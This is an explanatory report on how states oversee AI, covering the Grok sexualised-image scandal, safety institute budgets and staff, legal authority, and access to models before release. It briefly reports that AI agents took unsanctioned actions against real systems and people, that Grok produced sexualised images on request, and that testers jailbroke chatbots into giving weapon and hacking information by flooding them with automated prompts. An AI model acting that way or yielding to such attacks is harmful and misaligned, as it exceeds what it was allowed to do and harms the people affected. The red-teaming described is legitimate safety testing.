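# Gaps in national capacity to oversee AI, and how states could pool technical monitoring

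## What AI oversight requires and why many states cannot do it alone

AI oversight is the work of checking what AI systems can do, finding out when they cause harm, and making the companies behind them remedy it. Companies do much of this work on their own products, and governments, researchers, journalists and the public do the rest. Most countries use advanced models that a few foreign companies build and run, so a regulator often has to oversee a product whose makers, servers and records are all abroad. In January 2026, governments on several continents faced this problem within the same fortnight over a single chatbot.

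### The Grok case

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had a public account on the social network X, which xAI also owned at the time. Users could ask the account to alter a photograph of a real person, and it would post the result publicly. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and many users then asked it to undress other people. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. By their conservative estimate, at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

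From a random sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, estimated that there were about three million sexualised images in total, including some 23,000 of children. The figure for children is extrapolated from 101 images in the sample, and the Center's definition of "sexualised" included underwear and swimwear, so some of those pictures may have been legal in some countries. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, nevertheless repeats the figure as a minimum count of child sexual abuse images.

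Regulators responded quickly but separately. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same a day later, after judging X and xAI's replies to its earlier notices insufficient (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*). The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, the authorities in all three countries said they would restore access once the companies showed that they complied with local law.

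The European Commission had meanwhile ordered X to preserve its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualized AI deepfakes* (2026). The Commission opened its own formal investigation on 26 January. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that India demanded compliance reports, Brazil's chief prosecutor set a five-day deadline, French authorities raided X's offices in Paris, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter.

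On 8 January, X limited image generation on the platform to paying users. On 14 January, in a statement that DW quoted, it said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for all users, and would block the generation of such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The Record found it unclear what X was preventing. Just Security reads the episode as a company doing the legal minimum, country by country. That seems a fair description of the block by jurisdiction, but a little harsh on the editing restriction. Neither measure covered Grok's own app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that people could still make sexual images in private.

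The blocks in Southeast Asia were short. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted theirs on 23 January, and Indonesia followed at the start of February, after X sent a letter describing the steps it was taking (ProPakistani, *Grok is Now Unbanned in Indonesia But On One Condition*, 2026). The investigations have taken longer. Ofcom's public case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), still listed its investigation as open in mid-October, with no finding on whether X broke the law. In early December, Vergnolle still described the Commission's decision as yet to come. EU legislators acted before the Commission reached a decision. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*).

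### The tasks of oversight

The flood of images was an AI incident under the OECD's definition, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The definition covers use as well as malfunction, so it applies even though Grok did what its users asked. It excludes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, though some databases and laws include at least a few of them.

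Overseeing a system like Grok involves six tasks, roughly in this order.

1. Test models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It takes specialists to design one, computing power to run it, and a model to run it on, preferably before the public gets that model. X had a legal duty in the EU to assess the risks of its own service, but Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk.

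2. Learn of incidents. Testing never catches everything, so somebody has to notice harm after release. That requires reports from companies, a place for victims and users to complain, and people who read the press. Automated monitoring helps less than one might hope: Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. Grok was an unusually easy case, because the account posted in public and reporters could count its output from commercial data. Images that a user makes privately in an app leave no such trail.

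3. Investigate them. The aim is to find the root cause, meaning the underlying technical or organisational failure that produced the incident and could produce others. Investigators need logs of what users asked and what the system did, records of changes to the model and its safeguards, and some account of who approved what. Somebody has to secure this material before it disappears, hence the Commission's order to X. Investigators may also need to run tests of their own. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, records that Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok for February and March 2026, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices under Ofcom's control.

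4. Find patterns. A fault that looks like bad luck in one country may turn up in ten others. Seeing that takes many records in a comparable format and analysts with time to read them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, logged 362 incidents in 2025 and 233 in 2024, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, who treat such counts as a sign of a rising trend and not as a complete picture.

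5. Warn others. This needs a known contact in each government, some agreement on what deserves a message, and enough trust to send it early. Just Security points out that the parties to the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, have a contact network that runs day and night. An AI harm can travel through it only if the harm also happens to be a cybercrime.

6. Compel a remedy. A regulator needs a law that covers the company and a penalty that the company would rather avoid. Ofcom can fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases it can ask a court to have internet providers block the site. Somebody then has to check that the remedy works, which means testing again. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings by Reuters that Grok still produced sexualised images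 when prompted.

### Capacity, authority and access

States fall short on these tasks for different reasons, and money can fix only some of them. They may lack technical capacity, which is the staff, money, computing power and tools to test models and analyse incidents. They may lack legal authority, which is the power to demand information, tests or changes from a company and to punish a refusal. They may also have too little model access, which is what an outside tester or investigator may see and use. Access can range from the public chat window to internal logs or an unreleased model.

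Ofcom has the technical capacity to oversee some AI services but lacks the legal authority. It has researchers and formal powers over X, and it used both. But in February 2026 it said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service (Ofcom, 2026). More engineers would not have helped, because the limit was in the law. The UK's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share material with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. When a chatbot makes an image for one person without searching the internet, the image mostly falls outside the Act unless it is pornographic, and even then the duty is to keep children from accessing it. Ofcom could therefore pursue X over a picture that Grok posted in public, but could not pursue xAI for making the same picture in Grok's own app.

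Indonesia was closer to the opposite position. Its government had the authority to block Grok and did so within days, faster than any European regulator reached a decision. It restored access after X sent a letter describing its fixes, and ProPakistani reports that the ministry reserved the right to block Grok again if it found further violations. Finding violations is harder, because a ministry needs testers to compare a company's letter with what its system does, and it needs more access than an ordinary user has to learn why a safeguard failed.

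AI safety institutes have a different gap, which is that few can order a company to act on their findings. These are state-backed technical bodies, under varying official names, that test advanced models. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the best known, published an account of nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Only a body with skilled staff and working access to models can produce such findings. But Schwab and colleagues looked at twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, and found that almost every evaluation body there lacked the power to act on what it found.

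In one small episode of the Grok affair, a regulator had the capacity, authority and access to find a specific defect and get it fixed. While reviewing evidence it had obtained with its formal powers, Ofcom noticed that pornography behind X's age checks stayed visible, under certain conditions, to accounts whose users had never proved their age. Ofcom raised this with X, which changed the system immediately. Ofcom stresses that the fault had no direct connection to the reports about Grok that started the investigation.

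### Why the problem crosses borders

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build nearly all of them. Schwab and colleagues use the threshold in California's law on frontier AI, which is more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. Based on outside estimates of training compute up to July 2026, even the models from France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fall below it. States without a frontier developer have to govern models from companies that, as Schwab and colleagues put it, they can neither license nor tax.

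The same model then runs in every market. Schwab and colleagues use the example of sexual images of children, a problem that Grok brought to wide attention. The developer's choices about training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce these images. If it can, they can appear wherever people can use the model. A regulator in Manila or Nairobi has to deal with the results but has no part in those choices.

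Researchers disagree about whether a fix in one country spreads to others, and Schwab and colleagues set out both sides. One view is that companies can keep a single model, since building it is the expensive part, and vary what surrounds it, supplying full documentation to customers in the EU and very little elsewhere. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market costs more than adopting one standard worldwide. X responded to the Grok scandal with one restriction for all users and another that depended on the user's location. Location-based restrictions are the worry for small states, because a country that has not yet prohibited the images may not get the filter that countries with such a law get, even though the fault in the system is the same.

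Few governments could afford to do all six tasks alone. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), describes middle powers struggling with a widening gap in AI capacity, while private companies hold most of the data on what models can do and how they fail.

### What states can pool

Much of the technical work would serve many countries. States can pool their incident records, lend each other experts, run a test once and share the result, and jointly pay for one analysis of a failure that has hurt people in all of them. A finding about a model in one country is usually good evidence about it in another, allowing for differences in language and local law. In January 2026 the UK, Malaysia, India and the European Commission were all pressing the same company about the same feature, presumably with many of the same questions.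 One competent account of why the safeguards failed and whether the repairs worked would have been useful to all of them.

The power to compel normally stays national. Mann reports that when Ofcom opened its case, it said the Online Safety Act protects people in the UK and does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. The EU is the main exception, since its member states have passed laws that let the Commission investigate and fine a platform on behalf of all of them. That took decades of building common institutions, and no other group of countries has anything like it for AI.

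The Grok case only partly supports Just Security's argument that the failure was one of infrastructure rather than political will, and that nobody could have stopped the images without effective multilateral coordination. Regulators knew about the harm within days, without a shared detection system, because the images were public. An authority in xAI's home country might in principle have forced a worldwide change without a treaty. Shared monitoring would have helped more with what nobody outside the company could see, such as what people were making in the private app and whether the filters kept working after 14 January. It would not have given the Indonesian government any power over the company's California office.

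## Money, staff and computing power

The UK's AI Security Institute is among the largest government bodies that test AI models, but it is far smaller than the companies it examines. It reports a budget of £66 million (about $88 million) per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. A November 2026 commentary by Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin in the Slovenian newspaper Delo correctly put the institute's budget at almost $90 million. The commentary gave the institute's American counterpart $15 million, which is correct for 2026 but includes borrowed money.

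### Yearly budgets and other sums

The American body is CAISSI, a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and now has the name used on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It makes voluntary testing agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of hacking, biological and chemical risks, and assesses foreign models. It is also tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so it may not support foreign regulators.

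Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The other $5 million is half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. The centre is spreading the loan over two years, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. This is probably the award that the General Services Administration announced in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). An Associated Press report that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) mentions only the $10 million from Congress. The UK institute thus has almost six times as much as CAISI if the loan is included, and almost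 nine times as much if it is not.

A bill in the House of Representatives would raise the American centre's budget to $20 million a year, which Transformer describes as the most that a House budget rule allows. That is less than a quarter of the UK institute's budget. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that the centre would need about $100 million, which is more than the UK institute has.

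Several published figures for the British institute are much larger than its yearly budget. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the Centre for Future Generations, counted over £100 million of initial investment in 2024. The government's Spending Review set aside £240 million in June 2025, as part of a settlement covering several years, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express in May 2026, puts total government backing for the institute at £360 million. In October the government promised an additional £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for it. Treating the £240 million as a yearly sum would overstate the budget almost fourfold. If the institute spends the new £120 million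 over four years, its yearly budget will rise by £30 million, or nearly half.

The same Budget created the National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The unit gets £40 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

For other governments the published sums are harder to compare, since some are grants for setting up an office and some cover several years.

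| Body | Sum | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | One year | AI Security Institute |
| US CAISSI | $10 million, plus $5 million from a loan | One year (2026) | Transformer |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Set-up, as of 2024 | Centre for Future Generations |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Centre for Future Generations |
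| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million (US$37 million) | Set-up grant, 2022 | Centre for Future Generations |

Canada's funding averages C$10 million a year, which is less than CAISSI gets. The EU's money came from existing budgets and had to cover much more than testing, because the AI Office also enforces the AI Act. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations doubted that one office could do both jobs well. It noted that the AI Office had neither a head of its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist more than 104 days after its launch. Within 81 days, the British team had recruited people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. The comparison is two years old and is little guide to the AI Office today, but it shows that hiring takes time even when the budget is in place.

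The Centre found Japan's funding unclear in 2024. India also has an institute, according to the New York Times article, and Australia opened a centre in 2026 after Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, travelled there to meet government leaders.

Headcounts are even less exact than budgets. The UK institute's own page lists more than 100 technical staff, while the New York Times gives roughly 100 employees in total. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, so the American centre probably employs a few dozen people. By most accounts they are good, and Transformer calls the centre's technical talent some of the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

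The British institute's extra money may help it find more vulnerabilities. Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several that the institute found, and none from CAISI, the American centre. However, CAISI may have passed on findings privately. In June, the Trump administration also stopped it from publishing its assessments, though NIST's page still lists one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June.

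### Set against the developers

Anthropic had operating expenses of more than $12 billion last year, according to The AZB's *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package*. The AZB is a minor news site that does not name its source, so the figure is reliable only to an order of magnitude. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much as the British institute's yearly budget in under three days, and as much as CAISSI's appropriation in about seven hours. Governments do not need to match this spending, because testers do not have to train models or run them for millions of customers, as developers do.

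The number of models to test may be a fairer measure. Lee and Hedlin cite Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which counted 59 notable models from American developers last year and one from a British developer. If CAISSI spent its whole appropriation on testing those 59, it would have about $170,000 for each and nothing left for work on standards or foreign systems.

How far $170,000 goes depends on the test. Some tests, such as trying to get dangerous information out of a chatbot, take a few people a few days, plus the cost of the queries. The New York Times watched four of the British institute's specialists try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. Another time, the same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

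Other tests need far more preparation. In one of the institute's tests, models attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Staff have to design the attack and build a practice network beforehand, then judge how dangerous the result is. Running an existing test on the next model should be much cheaper, so a government with a hundred specialists can keep a stock of tests that a government with three cannot.

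Salaries take up less of the institute's budget than one might expect. Apart from senior leaders, staff earn at most £145,000 a year, so a hundred of them at the top rate would cost £14.5 million before pensions and taxes, less than a quarter of the budget. The rest has to cover managers, policy staff, outside research and running the tests.

### Countries without a testing body

Most countries have no such body. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, found none in Africa. They reviewed national AI strategies and the African Union's continental strategy, and reported that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

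If the 26.8% figure is a simple count, it must mean 11 states out of 41, because no other pair of whole numbers up to the African Union's 55 members rounds to that percentage. The measure would then leave out 14 members, and if none of them had done anything, the share for the whole continent would be 20%. "Any concrete activity" is also a low standard, which a state could presumably meet without employing anyone who can test a model. The paper is from 2025, so a few more states may have met it since.

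African governments could build on existing expertise. Segun and colleagues note that the continent has computer incident response teams, which deal with cyberattacks. These teams know how to take an urgent report, secure records and call their counterparts abroad, skills that an AI incident also requires. They would also have to learn how to find out why a chatbot's safeguards failed.

The gap extends beyond Africa. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which Segun and colleagues cite, found that most countries lack mechanisms to protect the human rights that AI puts at risk.

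China has money, a large AI industry and plenty of specialists, but some of the agencies that oversee AI there lack technical capacity, according to Lee and Hedlin, while many of the best specialists work in private research institutes that cannot demand anything from a developer. Lee and Hedlin also say that China has no specialised central authority for AI safety and that several ministries and agencies share the oversight. The New York Times lists China among the countries that have formed institutes like Britain's, which is compatible with Lee and Hedlin's account if the Chinese institute is not in charge.

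### Why specialists are hard to hire

The simplest reason is pay. Many of the British institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for jobs that pay at most £145,000, or about $195,000. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the July hearing that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISSI to attract them for "tours of duty", a phrase some of the British staff also use. This is a sensible way to hire people whom the government could never afford for a whole career, but they take their knowledge with them when they leave, quite possibly to a company that the office tests.

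Rules against conflicts of interest add to the financial cost of joining a government institute. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who helped to found the British institute and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion. Few candidates will make that sacrifice, but most governments would want to keep the rule.

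Political decisions also drive staff out. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the AI Security Institute's parent department on his first day in office. The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, estimates that each new department costs at least £15 million upfront, about twice what Congress gives CAISI in a year.

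Poorer countries face the same problems with less money, and their specialists can also emigrate. Xander Davies, who leads the British team that attacks chatbots, is a 25-year-old American who went to London after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. If the British government can recruit from the United States, it can also recruit from Ghana or Bangladesh. A Ghanaian ministry therefore competes for its own country's graduates with American companies and with foreign governments that offer the same kind of public-spirited work at several times the pay.

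### Computing power and languages

How much computing power a tester needs depends on how the developer releases the model. Most American frontier models run only on servers that the developer controls, so the tester sends in prompts, sometimes for a fee, and needs few chips of its own. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without permission, but the tester has to own or rent machines that can run it, and these are expensive for the largest models.

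The UK institute has enough computing power, at least on paper, through its priority access to the national research computers. Lee and Hedlin regard it as an open question whether any US government body should have enough to run its own tests. They also see a shortage of computing power in China, among companies and evaluators as well as in government.

African states are in an even weaker position. Segun and colleagues count scarce computing power among the continent's main risks and describe how foreign companies are filling the gap, with Huawei planning $430 million of data centres in Africa and Alibaba selling cloud services in South Africa. An African regulator that wanted to test an open-weight Chinese model might have to rent the machines from a Chinese technology company. This could work well, but the company could have a conflict of interest if the results were bad for it or one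 of its partners.

Rich governments also accept some dependence of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, up to £200 million in credits for their models. That is about three times the AI Security Institute's yearly budget. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, and the lab can spend them only on those companies' models.

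Testing in local languages is a smaller expense, but a persistent one. An English test doesn't show whether a model would also refuse a dangerous request in Hausa or Amharic. To find out, someone who speaks the language has to write the prompts, judge the answers and recognise threats that a literal translation would miss. Segun and colleagues report that during Kenya's 2022 election campaign, altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions. A tester in London would be unlikely to know those stories. Segun and colleagues propose test suites for more than 25 African languages as part of an early-warning system. African institutions could do this work better than the British institute, and probably for less.

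### What poorer states should pay for first

A finance minister whose country has too few nurses may reasonably ask why it should pay for technical monitoring of AI. One answer is that it should not, or not yet, and should instead spend the money on ordinary regulators and on reducing harms that people already suffer.

The examples that Segun and colleagues collect give this view considerable support. Activists in Zimbabwe fear that the authorities will use new facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo for surveillance. Police in Uganda say that such cameras helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists there worry about what else the police will do with them. In Ethiopia, deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech inflamed ethnic conflict during the Tigray war. Before Ghana's last presidential election, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments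 for its social media accounts, until OpenAI banned it. A data protection authority with real powers, an independent election commission and a court that can restrain the police would help with most of these cases, while a team that can measure whether a model can carry out a 32-step network attack would help with almost none.

Some governments would use technical skill to watch their opponents rather than to check on foreign companies, and their citizens may be safer if those governments do not acquire it. In 2022 the Nigerian government sought backend access to Twitter so that it could delete posts.

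Segun and colleagues reply that Africa cannot wait to address the dangers of frontier models until it has dealt with other dangers. The same models are on sale there, and existing weaknesses may make the damage worse. Governments and donors are pressing ahead with AI to speed up development, so safety checks have to be in place when the products arrive. Segun and colleagues also fear that if Africans stay out of the discussion, the rules will reflect British and American concerns and neglect lost jobs and other social effects. Their five-point plan covers both present and future harms. It starts with the human rights of the people most exposed to economic harm from AI, then calls for a single African AI Safety Institute for the continent rather than one for each state.

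The reply is strongest where the two kinds of spending would pay for the same specialists. An election commission that must decide overnight whether a recording is fake needs somebody who understands how software makes fakes, and a data protection authority needs somebody who can check what a company's system does with personal data. If a state puts its first few specialists into existing regulators, they can work on present harms and also read a foreign institute's test report critically. Ten people on the top British rate would cost £1.45 million a year, and local salaries would normally be lower. The reply is much weaker as a case for every state to build a frontier testing laboratory, which would spend scarce money repeating experiments that the British institute has already done. The Nigerian example is a reason to put specialists in independent bodies and keep them away from the security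 services, though some countries may have no such body.

Poorer states may soon be able to borrow some of the other capacity they need. At the start of December 2026, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham said that he was opening up the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries to help ensure the safety of frontier models. The institute mainly studies severe dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that escape control, and it has no particular expertise in police cameras. Its most relevant work for the African examples is on manipulation, including a study which found that chatbots can change people's political opinions. Kenyan election officials would still need to find out whether chatbots can do this in Swahili.

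## Legal authority and access to models

The AI Security Institute has no legal right to see new models, so Burnham can offer other countries its staff and methods but not that right. The institute tests what companies choose to submit, and in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to submit models until American officials had seen them. A bigger budget would not have helped, since the institute already had the staff and computers to do the tests.

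### What the law requires of developers

In most countries without a frontier developer, no law requires a company to have its model tested. The best evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who read the AI rules of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions in June and July 2026. They looked for duties to assess severe risks, to evaluate models or check claims about them, and to report serious incidents. They also looked for prohibitions and any arrangements for detecting breaches. The nineteen jurisdictions were the UK, France, Germany, Switzerland, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Canada, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Australia.

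The team worked from statutes, regulations, official guidance, national strategies and pending bills, and excluded news reports and summaries. They made each relevant section of a document one record, and coded it for whom it addresses, whether it is binding law and what happens to anyone who ignores it. An AI model made the first pass through most of the texts, and a researcher then checked every entry against the original.

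The team recorded a "confirmed absence" when a completed search found nothing in one of the four areas, because a blank could also mean that nobody had looked. South Africa, which withdrew its draft national AI policy in April, has a confirmed absence in all four. These findings depend on the quality of the searches, and the team relied on machine translation for texts in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean. The study also leaves out defence and national security, where governments often keep the rules secret.

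The search produced 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 (22%) are binding law, and 44 of those come from the EU and Brazil. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

The rules on evaluation are weaker still. Of 136 provisions on testing or verifying AI, six are binding, and two of those place a duty on the company that built the model. These are Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires adversarial testing of the most powerful models, and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. The study's abstract contradicts this count by stating that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty, so two is best read as a maximum. Nearly all the other provisions are guidance, strategy or bills that have not passed. Ninety of the 136 rely on self-assessment, while thirty allow for an independent tester. Most provisions name a kind of test without defining a passing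 result.

Guidance that isn't legally binding can still compel companies, though. A Japanese expert told the team that people who receive a ministry's guidance take it to mean "obey", and a bank in the UAE that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. The 22% therefore probably understates the share of these rules that companies follow in practice. It still reflects the position of developers fairly well, because the Japanese ministries secure compliance mainly through government purchasing, and a central bank has power only over the firms it licenses.

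Most prohibitions on AI apply only once a model is in use, so enforcing them does not require access before release. Of the 127 prohibitions mapped across twenty jurisdictions, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Testers can look for a forbidden capability before release, but a forbidden use can be detected only after it happens, and more than half of the prohibitions do not assign anyone to detect violations. Participants at the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a meeting on AI and the rule of law, judged bans necessary in seven areas, including offensive hacking and help with weapons of mass destruction. The mapping found only one prohibition concerning such weapons and none on hacking capabilities.

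The people who can test AI and the people who can punish companies mostly work in different institutions. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only one of these bodies, the EU's AI Office, can act on what it finds. Almost half of the 144 public bodies named in the documents have enforcement powers, but most of the 144 are ministries and regulators that existed long before they were given work on AI. Of the 31 bodies designed specifically for AI, four have enforcement powers, including one that is only proposed in a Kenyan bill.

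Schwab and colleagues point out that a national parliament could join the two without waiting for a treaty. The British government has so far chosen not to. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it planned to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

### Authority is not the only gap

Schwab and colleagues conclude that the important gap outside the EU is in authority rather than capability. This is plainly right for the UK, but as a general claim it goes beyond their data, because they recorded each body's formal powers and not its staff, budget or skills. They acknowledge this limitation and list capacity among the subjects for future research.

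The study's list of evaluation bodies also weakens the claim for nearly half the sample. It shows none for Brazil, Chile, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Taiwan or the UAE, a group that includes every African and Latin American country in the study. The list may be incomplete, since it includes only bodies that official documents name, and Kenya belongs to the international network of testing institutes even though the list shows no body there. Israel, Taiwan and the UAE could presumably afford to set up an institute. But if Peru adopted the EU's AI Act, it would have the authority to evaluate frontier models and, as far as the study shows, no office that could do it.

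The sample leaves out most poor countries. It includes three of the African Union's 55 members and omits Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, the three countries that blocked Grok. The team chose jurisdictions that matter as markets, regional rule-makers or participants in international talks, based partly on which languages its members could read. It warns against generalising from them.

The EU may have the opposite problem from Britain, since Schwab and colleagues cite an assessment that the AI Office has too few resources for its mandate. The office has hired outside help, including METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027. Authority is therefore probably the main gap for the ten jurisdictions that have an institute other than the AI Office. Most other jurisdictions would have hardly anyone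 to carry out a law on testing.

### How voluntary access works

Where no law compels access, the developer decides who may test its model, which version they get, and how much they may see beyond the model's answers. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the UK institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had both Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models, before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

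The developer also decides how long testers have access. Private testers such as METR and Apollo Research work under similar voluntary arrangements, and according to research that Schwab and colleagues cite, evaluators find that access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. American agencies may get more time. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed at the start of June asks developers to let the agencies test models for 30 days before release. This is also a request, but the government making it can stop the developer from exporting the model.

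In return for testing models, a government gets early warning of what they can do. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the UK government wrote to business leaders that the institute had found Mythos substantially more capable of cyberattacks than any model it had assessed before. The institute also estimated that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, down from every eight. The government could not have got this warning by waiting for a public launch, because Anthropic was giving Mythos only to organisations it had approved.

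The company does not have to invite the same testers next time. It can exclude them by choice, or because its government asks or orders it to. The institute has no contract or statute to invoke, so it can only complain or ask a minister to lobby.

### The American block on British testing

In June 2026 US authorities discovered a jailbreak (a way round the built-in safeguards) in Anthropic's models. They then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of Financial Times reporting, adds that the ban extended to foreigners working for American AI companies. The European Commission said security was a shared problem and the measures should not discriminate against partners. By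 August the UK's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit the model to the UK institute. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that nobody outside the United States had the model. He also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

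Three weeks later it appeared to close completely. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official called the request "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The stated aim was to ensure the models were secure before partners received them, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Burnham was in New York that week, proposing that the institute play a leading role in AI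 safety worldwide.

It is uncertain whether the same request explains the refusal of access to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that it does. Minval Politika's account says only that some British officials suspected it, without confirmation. The official's remark about "every new frontier model" makes LBC's version more plausible. But the institute received Astra at about the same time, which counts against that version, although American testers may have finished with Astra first.

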